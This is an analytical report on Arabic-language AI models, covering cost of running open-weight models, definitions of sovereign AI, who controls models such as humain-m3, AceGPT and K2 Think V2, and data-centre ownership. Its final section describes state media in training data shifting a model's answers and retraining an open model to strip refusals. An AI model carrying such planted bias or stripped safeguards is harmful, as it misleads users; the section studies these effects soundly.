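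That effect is real but modest compared with the effect of income. It is also hard to be sure that language causes it, because countries where low-resource languages dominate may have weaker schools, fewer office jobs or less news about AI than their income suggests. A regression on country averages can only partly correct for this. The averages may also hide large differences within a country. An educated minority who use a chatbot in English or French can keep the national figure up even if the chatbot isn't useful to most of the population. Surveying individuals about which language they use with a model, and why they stopped if they did, would settle much more than another comparison of countries.

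Some people shut out of American services use Chinese ones instead. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had nearly a quarter of the market in Syria and about the same in Iran, far above its share in most countries where ChatGPT is available. DeepSeek is free and its models have open weights.

### Running an open model

Open weights remove the first condition almost entirely. Anyone who has downloaded a model can run it in any country, without an account, a payment card or an internet connection. The other conditions then depend on hardware, mainly memory.

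The settings that Inception42 recommends for the smaller Jais 2 model store each of its 8 billion parameters in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so the weights take up 16 gigabytes and fit on a single graphics chip. The 70-billion-parameter version needs 140 gigabytes. That requires at least two H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and two leave little memory for long conversations. Users can cut the memory needed for the weights to a quarter by compressing them to about 4 bits each, though this reduces quality somewhat.

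Memory also limits speed. To produce each token for one user, the computer has to read every weight once, so the top speed is roughly its memory read rate divided by the size of the model. A good laptop reads about 100 gigabytes a second.

| | Jais 2, 8 billion | Jais 2, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights, 16 bits | 16 GB | 140 GB |
| Memory for weights, 4 bits | 4 GB | 35 GB |
| Download of the 16-bit version at 10 megabits a second | 3.6 hours | 31 hours |
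| Suitable computer, 16 bits | One graphics card with 24 GB | Two H100s |
| Suitable computer, 4 bits | Ordinary laptop with 16 GB | Expensive laptop or workstation with 64 GB |
| Top speed on a laptop, 4 bits | 25 tokens a second | 3 tokens a second |

At those speeds, a 300-token answer takes 12 seconds from the small model and 105 seconds from the large one. Willison ran a Qwen model of intermediate size, with 27 billion parameters, on his laptop in November 2026. A laptop like that costs more than most Egyptians earn in several months. None of these models would fit on a phone with 2 gigabytes of memory.

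The small model is also a good deal weaker. Inception42 tested it on requests with precise conditions, such as a minimum number of words, and it met every condition in 58 per cent of the Arabic requests and 63 per cent of the English ones. The best model of similar size in that comparison, Cohere's Arabic version of Command R7B, met them all in 62 per cent of the Arabic requests. On the questions about Arab customs, the small Jais model scored about 20 points below GPT-5. A person with a laptop and no access to ChatGPT would still be much better off with it than with nothing, and could use it on battery power during a power cut.

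Open weights help more when an organisation runs one model for many people. Renting two H100s at $3 an hour each to run the 70-billion-parameter model costs about $53,000 a year, which a university, bank or telephone company can afford but most individuals can't.

Sharing also sharply lowers the price per token, because the chip can read a weight once and use it for many conversations. Inception42's example settings for the small model allow 256 requests at a time. If one H100 generated 20 tokens a second for each, it would produce 18 million tokens an hour at 16 cents per million, compared with Sonnet's price of $15. But the chip costs the same when idle. If it were busy only 1 per cent of the time, each million tokens would cost $16, and the organisation would save money by buying them from Anthropic. A service in a small language, with few users spread through the day, can easily have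 usage that low.

Advanced AI chips are harder to export than model weights. Ordinary civilian software can now go to Syria without an American licence, but according to OFAC, the US government still reviews other exports with possible military uses case by case. Advanced AI chips fall into that category. A university in Damascus could download the larger Jais 2 in a few days but then have to wait for permission to import the chips to run it.

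## Sovereignty: who controls a national language model

A university that can download a model but can't import the chips to run it controls only part of what it needs. Many governments want more control through what they call sovereign AI, meaning AI whose data, computing power, models and rules a state can control under its own law. *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户”* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet 华尔街见闻, cites a count by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, of 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries by mid-2026. Governments had added 41 of them since January, more than in all of 2024.

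### What sovereign AI covers

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, divide it into four parts:

- data: ownership, selection and governance of the text for training and of the information a system handles in use
- compute: chips, servers and cloud services
- models: control over the language models themselves
- norms: how far a system reflects local languages, values and cultural priorities

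Other writers define sovereignty differently. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) uses the same four parts but defines norms as regulation, safety protocols and ethical guidelines. Under that definition, a country with strict AI laws could score well on norms without having a model that writes its language properly. Cellucci and Singh, whose definition appears in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), leave out norms and add control over interactions, which means keeping users' questions and the model's answers within the country's data boundaries. They also count commissioning a model as controlling it, so a government could meet that part of their definition without training a model itself.

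A model's country of development indicates who paid for and directed the work, but sovereignty depends on who can run, change or stop the model now. Siraj, for example, is an Emirati product based on OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1. A Tunisian ministry that downloaded the smaller Jais 2 model would have more control over it than most of Siraj's customers have over Siraj, even though Tunisia had no part in developing Jais.

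Storing data domestically doesn't guarantee control over it. Singh and Sengupta point out that a law can require data to stay in a country and still let foreign companies access and manage it. An Egyptian hospital might keep its records in Cairo on an American company's servers. US authorities could still demand those records, because American law lets them demand data from American companies wherever it is stored.

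Even full legal control of a language model may not give a country practical control of it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which covers jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to run and adapt a system. A ministry has only legal sovereignty if it owns a model but lacks engineers who can retrain it or enough electricity for the servers.

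### A formula and its limits

Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consulting firm Accenture, treat sovereignty as a matter of degree and propose a formula for it. Spending on each part buys a capacity between 0 and 1, with diminishing returns. For data, the capacity is *D* = 1 − *e*^(−*ax*), where *x* is the spending and *a* is how efficiently the country turns money into capacity. Compute (*C*) and norms work the same way. Control over models also gets a bonus if the country has both data and compute:

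*M* = 1 − *e*^(−*ax*) + *θDC*, up to a maximum of 1

Here *θ* is the strength of the bonus. Suppose a country's spending on models contributes 0.3 to its control over models, its data capacity is 0.5, its compute capacity is 0.8 and *θ* is 0.5. Its control over models is then 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. Without compute, it would be 0.3, however much data the country had. The overall sovereignty score is a weighted average of the four capacities.

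The formula also gives a best level of openness to foreign partners, from 0 (isolation) to 1:

*O** = (1 − *α*)*g*/(*λp*) − 1/*k*

In the formula, *α* is the weight a government gives to sovereignty, the benefits of openness depend on *g* and *k*, and its risks depend on *λ* and *p*. Singh and Sengupta conclude that neither isolation nor complete openness is usually best, and recommend "managed interdependence". That may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from the formula, because they don't estimate the values that determine the best level of openness. With *α* at 0.7, *g* and *p* at 1 and *k* at 4, the best level is 0.35 if *λ* is 0.5, but it is 1 (complete openness) if *λ* is 0.24 or less, and 0 (isolation) if *λ* is 1.2 or more.

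A bigger problem is that openness has no effect on the sovereignty score. The formula counts no loss of control when a government builds its national model on a Chinese one. Because the score is a weighted average, plentiful chips can also make up for a missing model, although they would be little help to a ministry whose supplier had cut it off. It is more useful to examine real models part by part and ask what would happen if a supplier left.

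### Who made humain-m3

Saudi Arabia's humain-m3 is the hardest case to classify. HUMAIN announced it in Riyadh on 3 September 2026. HUMAIN's press release describes the model as "Developed by MiniMax" in the headline and as "commissioned by HUMAIN and delivered by MiniMax" in the text, which GDN Online reproduced almost word for word.

| Stage | Who did it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | It is MiniMax's own general model |
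| Further pre-training on over a trillion Arabic tokens | Very probably MiniMax | HUMAIN credits MiniMax with development and delivery, but names nobody for this stage |
| Safety training | Not named | Still unfinished at the announcement |
| Commissioning and hosting | HUMAIN | The preview runs on its platform, HUMAIN Node |

Many press reports give HUMAIN a larger role. 华尔街见闻 says HUMAIN built the model from MiniMax's. It also attributes the improvement in Arabic to post-training alone, although HUMAIN's release describes further pre-training. HUMAIN hasn't disclosed who collected the Arabic text, who owns it now, or where the training took place.

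Saudi Arabia could easily have afforded to run the Arabic training itself. The model has 428 billion parameters but uses about 23 billion for each token. Training it on a trillion tokens takes 1.4 × 10²³ operations by the rule of thumb, or about 96,000 hours on an H100. Renting the chips would cost about $290,000, or a little over $1 million if they ran as slowly as Qatar's did. HUMAIN was therefore mainly paying for experience and speed. It announced the Arabic model only three months after MiniMax released M3. M3 was already good at Arabic, averaging 80.3 per cent on the tests where humain-m3 later averaged 89.4.

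humain-m3 counts as a Saudi model under the definition of country of development if HUMAIN directed the work as well as paying for it. The word "commissioned" suggests that it did, but a customer who commissions a project may direct it closely or only specify the result.

The licence also limits Saudi control. HUMAIN planned to release the weights in October 2026 under the MiniMax Community License, once safety training was complete. It doesn't appear to have announced the release since. The base model already has a licence of that name, and SemiAnalysis stresses that it is not the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. According to PulseAugur's *MiniMax AI releases open-weight multimodal M3 model*, companies with less than $20 million in annual revenue can use M3 commercially for free if they notify MiniMax.

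If humain-m3 gets the same terms, a small Saudi start-up could use it freely. But a large Saudi bank or telephone company that wanted to run its own copy would presumably need permission from a company in Shanghai, even though the Saudi state paid for the model. HUMAIN may have negotiated better terms for itself or its customers.

### AceGPT and K2 Think V2

Chinese and Saudi researchers developed the Arabic model AceGPT together in 2023. They came from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data. Huang Huang, Fei Yu and colleagues further trained the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 on Arabic text.

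AceGPT's developers wanted it to answer as an Arab user would expect, so they fine-tuned it on questions that Arabic speakers had asked online, with answers written by GPT-4. For a last round of training, they also used GPT-4 to judge which of two answers was better. Al-Khalifa and colleagues list this reinforcement learning from AI feedback among AceGPT's distinctive features. It is a cheap way to get thousands of judgements, but it meant relying on an American model to judge what suited Arab users.

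K2 Think V2, by contrast, is not derived from any foreign model. MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi released it in January 2026 and calls it "fully sovereign". It has 70 billion parameters and works through problems step by step before answering. The first K2 Think, released four months earlier, was built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. For the second version, MBZUAI started from K2-V2, a general model it had trained from scratch, and published the training data and code along with the weights. MBZUAI later built K2 Horizon, the basis of Jais 3.

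"Fully sovereign" fairly describes K2 Think V2 and its data, but not the hardware, which came from American chip designers. MBZUAI built the model mainly for mathematics, science and programming, and most of its training text is English, so it is not an Arabic model in the sense that Jais is.

The table shows how far institutions in each model's home country control the four parts. A score of 0 means foreign organisations control the part, 1 means control is shared, and 2 means the country could carry on alone. The home country is Saudi Arabia for AceGPT and humain-m3, and the United Arab Emirates for K2 Think V2. The scores are rough judgements, especially for humain-m3.

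| Part | AceGPT | humain-m3 | K2 Think V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 1: the team chose the Arabic text, but Meta chose the rest | 0 or 1: HUMAIN hasn't disclosed who holds the Arabic text | 2: MBZUAI chose and published it |
| Compute | 1: American chips, but one is enough to run it | 1: HUMAIN's platform, American chips | 1: American chips |
| Models | 1: the team can retrain it, under Meta's licence | 1: HUMAIN hosts it, under MiniMax's licence | 2: MBZUAI built every stage |
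| Norms | 1: Arab users' questions, GPT-4's judgements | 1: made for Arabic, but nobody has named who sets its safety rules | 1: MBZUAI sets the rules, but little of the training is local |

K2 Think V2 scores highest of the three, although it is the least focused on Arabic. Governments may therefore need to spend their money differently depending on whether they want independence from foreign developers or good Arabic. Abu Dhabi funds both goals, and Jais 3 combines them.

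### If a foreign supplier withdraws

Suppose that foreign suppliers suddenly withdrew their chips, cloud services, base models or updates. The table shows what each model would lose.

| Withdrawn | AceGPT | humain-m3 | K2 Think V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | At once: nothing. Later: very little, because it runs on one graphics card | At once: nothing. Later: capacity to serve users, as chips fail | At once: nothing. Later: capacity to serve users and train a successor |
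| Cloud | At once: any service on foreign servers. Later: nothing, because anyone can run a copy | At once: any part of the service on foreign servers. Later: little, if HUMAIN has the weights and enough chips | At once: any service on foreign servers. Later: nothing, because the weights are public |
| Base model | At once: nothing, because Meta can't recall Llama 2. Later: newer versions to build on | At once: perhaps the right to use it, depending on the contract. Later: MiniMax's next model | Nothing |
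| Updates | At once: nothing. Later: help from the partners in Shenzhen | At once: nothing. Later: corrections and newer knowledge, unless HUMAIN can train it | Nothing, if MBZUAI keeps its staff |

None of the three models would stop working immediately without new chips. At 16 bits per parameter, humain-m3 needs 856 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a single server with eight Nvidia H200s. But chips fail over time. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded about 220 faults in the chips or their memory in 54 days, a rate of roughly 9 per cent a year. If every such fault destroyed a chip, a stock of 800 would shrink to about 500 in five years. Most faults are less serious, so an embargo would do more harm by stopping a country from keeping up than by shutting down the models it already has.

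Siraj is more exposed than any of the three. If OpenAI ended the arrangement and Inception42 had no copy of the model, ministries that use Siraj could lose it the same day. Such a loss is plausible after June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks. 华尔街见闻 presents that episode as a reason for governments to prefer open models they can run themselves. It also reports that the number of sovereign AI projects that train an open-weight base model locally more than doubled between the end of 2024 and June 2026.

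Losing updates would cause harm more slowly. Singh and Sengupta warn that a model can start out under national control and become dependent again through later training, user feedback and connections to foreign services. With humain-m3, dependence could instead decrease over time, since HUMAIN might accept MiniMax's updates at first and gradually learn to make its own.

HUMAIN says it wants to be able to change suppliers. According to Middle East AI News, it plans to treat models as interchangeable layers on HUMAIN Node while keeping the same chips, data and security underneath. If MiniMax left, HUMAIN could then take another open model and repeat the Arabic training for perhaps $1 million in chip rental. But it would need the trillion tokens of Arabic text. If only MiniMax has them, HUMAIN would have to use the smaller collections behind ALLaM. Owning the Arabic text therefore probably matters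 more to Saudi independence than owning the current model, which will be out of date in a year or two.

### Who controls the data centres

Many governments build data centres at home partly to reduce their dependence on other countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this works, using public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. The projects represent about $360 billion of investment. The paper looked for the nationality of each project's operator, the company that runs the site or provides its cloud services.

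| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic company | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

Who operates a data centre matters because a state can claim authority over its own companies abroad as well as over activity on its territory. Saudi Arabia and the United States can both claim authority over an American-run data centre in Riyadh. Richardson and colleagues combine their results with an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies also run 48 per cent of the rest, the US government could have some legal claim over 76 per cent of the total (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). They caution that a legal claim does not guarantee control,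 which depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments.

Their conclusion that foreign operators may dominate is less certain than the American figure. Their figure of 53 per cent for foreign companies' share of investment appears to include Chinese companies' data centres in China. Only about 1 per cent of investment is in projects that Chinese companies run elsewhere, so the foreign share should be about 49 per cent. If every unidentified operator were domestic, domestic companies would have a slight majority. The data also end in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest Gulf projects, and investment is an imperfect measure of computing power.

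Every AI project with available information about its graphics chips used American designs. A country that builds a data centre still depends on those designs, even if a national company runs it.

The United States has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to the Gulf since 2023. In November 2025, its Commerce Department allowed HUMAIN and Abu Dhabi's G42 to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Building Arabic models requires far fewer chips than this, but the US government can still attach conditions to the chips.

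Those conditions can also cover a country's dealings with other partners. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations before Microsoft invested in it in 2024, and Singh and Sengupta note that an assurance agreement between the two governments accompanied the deal. In October 2023 the Financial Times reported that some people at KAUST feared that collaborations with Chinese researchers, including the one on AceGPT, might keep the university from getting the American chips it was awaiting for a new supercomputer.

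Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) describes Saudi Arabia as deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing major American partnerships. Using suppliers from rival countries protects Saudi Arabia if one withdraws, but also gives each a reason to object to the other.

A new American rule makes this balance harder to keep. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. HUMAIN might need a licence if MiniMax trained a successor to humain-m3 on HUMAIN's American chips. The rule shouldn't affect Saudi companies in the same way if they only run a finished Chinese model on their own servers, because they would not be supplying a Chinese company. It could still affect them indirectly if Chinese developers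 had fewer chips and released new base models less often.

### FedAI

The Emirati government is trying to combine foreign technology with domestic control. On 25 November 2026 its cabinet unveiled FedAI, a platform for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks instead of only answering questions (The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026)). The government wants agents in half of its sectors, services and processes within two years.

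Wamda's *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem as founding partner* (2026) calls FedAI a sovereign platform. Its first 17 partners include the Emirati companies e& and Arabic.AI, but also Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud. CairoScene's *UAE Government Announces 17 Partners for Federal Agentic AI Platform* (2026) reports that FedAI's agents will run on government-controlled infrastructure.

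If so, FedAI will probably keep citizens' data and ministries' questions inside the country. The government's control over the models depends on what each partner supplies, which Wamda doesn't explain. A partner might leave a copy of its model on government servers, so the service could continue without the partner. Or it might only provide a connection to a model on its own servers, which it could cut off. The difference matters more for agents than for chatbots. A civil servant can write a letter without a chatbot, but if agents issue half of a ministry's permits and then stop, the ministry may no longer have enough staff to do the work by hand.

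The government could run drills in which it disconnects one foreign partner for a day to see which services fail, much as hospitals test their generators. Singh and Sengupta recommend similar safeguards for India, including contracts with exit terms and domestic replacements for critical tasks.

### Do countries need their own models?

Governments often justify national models by the real risk of losing access to foreign ones. A ministry could also protect itself by running a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, such as Qwen or Gemma, on its own servers, where it could keep using the model through any dispute with Alibaba or Google. The risk is therefore a better argument for open weights and domestic servers than for training a national model.

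The better argument for a national model is that even after a country downloads a foreign one, global developers still decide which dialects to test, which mistakes to fix and when to drop an old version, and Sudanese or Yemeni users have little influence on them. A country that trains models has people who can correct an error about the law or add a dialect without asking a foreign company. Having a usable model of its own may also help it bargain with foreign suppliers. Singh and Sengupta likewise want governments to judge programmes by whether institutions can audit and adapt their models over time, not by how many chips they buy.

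Critics object that Arab countries are duplicating one another's work. The teams behind Jais, ALLaM, Fanar and Karnak, for instance, all needed cleaned Arabic text and repeated much of the work of filtering it. Al-Khalifa and colleagues, who work at Saudi and Qatari institutions, write that most projects in the region have developed independently. They propose a consortium to prepare datasets centrally, make better use of computing power, coordinate research, and arrange data sharing, joint models and regional funding.

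The duplication wastes relatively little money on computing. If all 22 members of the Arab League adapted an open model as Qatar did, renting the chips would cost about $5 million in total. Separate models also let users compare answers and give them an alternative if one programme closes. Duplicated work on data is harder to justify, because a good transcript of Sudanese speech is equally useful to every developer. At the price African Next Voices paid, recording 1,000 hours in each of 30 dialects would cost about $7.3 million. Arab governments could share that cost and still train their own models.

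A consortium would also have to survive political disputes. Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut ties with Qatar in June 2017 and did not restore them until January 2021. If the region had shared a supercomputer in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi, Qatar's researchers would probably have lost access. Openly published datasets are safer because every member can keep a copy, which is another reason to share data and tests before attempting a joint model.

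Another criticism is that "sovereign AI" budgets pay for buildings and chips but do little for Arabic. The Saudi spending plans support this. The data centres can earn money from foreign customers and host popular services, which need far more computing to run than to train, but they don't produce any Arabic text.

Singh and Sengupta suggest linking the two kinds of spending. For the Gulf, they propose keeping national clusters busy more than 75 per cent of the time and using 40 per cent of the booked hours for fine-tuning and testing in Arabic. The principle is sensible, but the target is unrealistic for clusters of the size now planned. With 35,000 chips, the Arabic share would be about 92 million chip-hours a year, enough to train the larger Jais 2 more than 140 times. There isn't nearly enough Arabic text to make good use of that much computing. A fixed share of the budget for collecting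 text, paying annotators and testing dialects would do more for the language than a share of the chip-hours.

### State influence on what a model says

The most serious objection to national models is that a government that controls a model can also control its answers. Giving a model "local values" can mean teaching it how Moroccans celebrate a wedding, or teaching it to refuse to discuss a minister's conduct. Emirati law makes it a crime to publish material online that mocks the state or damages its reputation, so a developer in Abu Dhabi has reason to be cautious even without direct pressure from officials. MBZUAI's own researchers judged sensitive Arabic answers separately from a government's and an opposition's viewpoint, and showed how much the standard for an acceptable answer can vary.

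One way a state can influence a model is to have developers train it to refuse certain questions, which is fairly easy to detect. In a 2026 study, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu compared Chinese and foreign models on 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused far more often, and their answers were more often short or inaccurate.

State influence through the training text is harder to see. In *Propaganda is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (2025), Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues found large amounts of Chinese state-coordinated media in public training datasets. When they trained an open model further on such text, its answers became more favourable to China's leaders and institutions. This before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the text caused the change. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English,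 though nobody may have intended this.

The same could happen in Arabic. State news agencies supply stories to newspapers across the Arab world, and a developer who keeps every near-copy in the training data gives the official version more weight. Global models would train on this text too, so avoiding national models wouldn't solve the problem. Foreign models also carry their developers' values, as AceGPT's reliance on GPT-4 illustrates. A user who can choose between an Emirati, a Qatari, an American and a Chinese model is better protected than one who must rely on any one of them. The danger is greatest if a state promotes its own model and blocks the others.

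Open weights also help, because other developers can retrain the model. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, to answer questions it had avoided, and released the result. Retraining can remove a refusal with fairly little work, but it can't easily add facts that were missing from the training text.

K2 Think V2 suits a test of state influence because MBZUAI published the model's training data. Researchers could search it for official news stories, then ask the model the same questions about the Emirati government and several others, in Arabic and English, before and after fine-tuning. If answers about the Emirates became more favourable after fine-tuning while answers about the other governments did not, the developers' choices would be the likely cause. With humain-m3, researchers would need to ask about the Saudi and Chinese governments in particular,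 since the model has a Saudi customer and a Chinese developer. Comparing humain-m3 with MiniMax-M3 would show which refusals came from the base model and which appeared during the work for HUMAIN.
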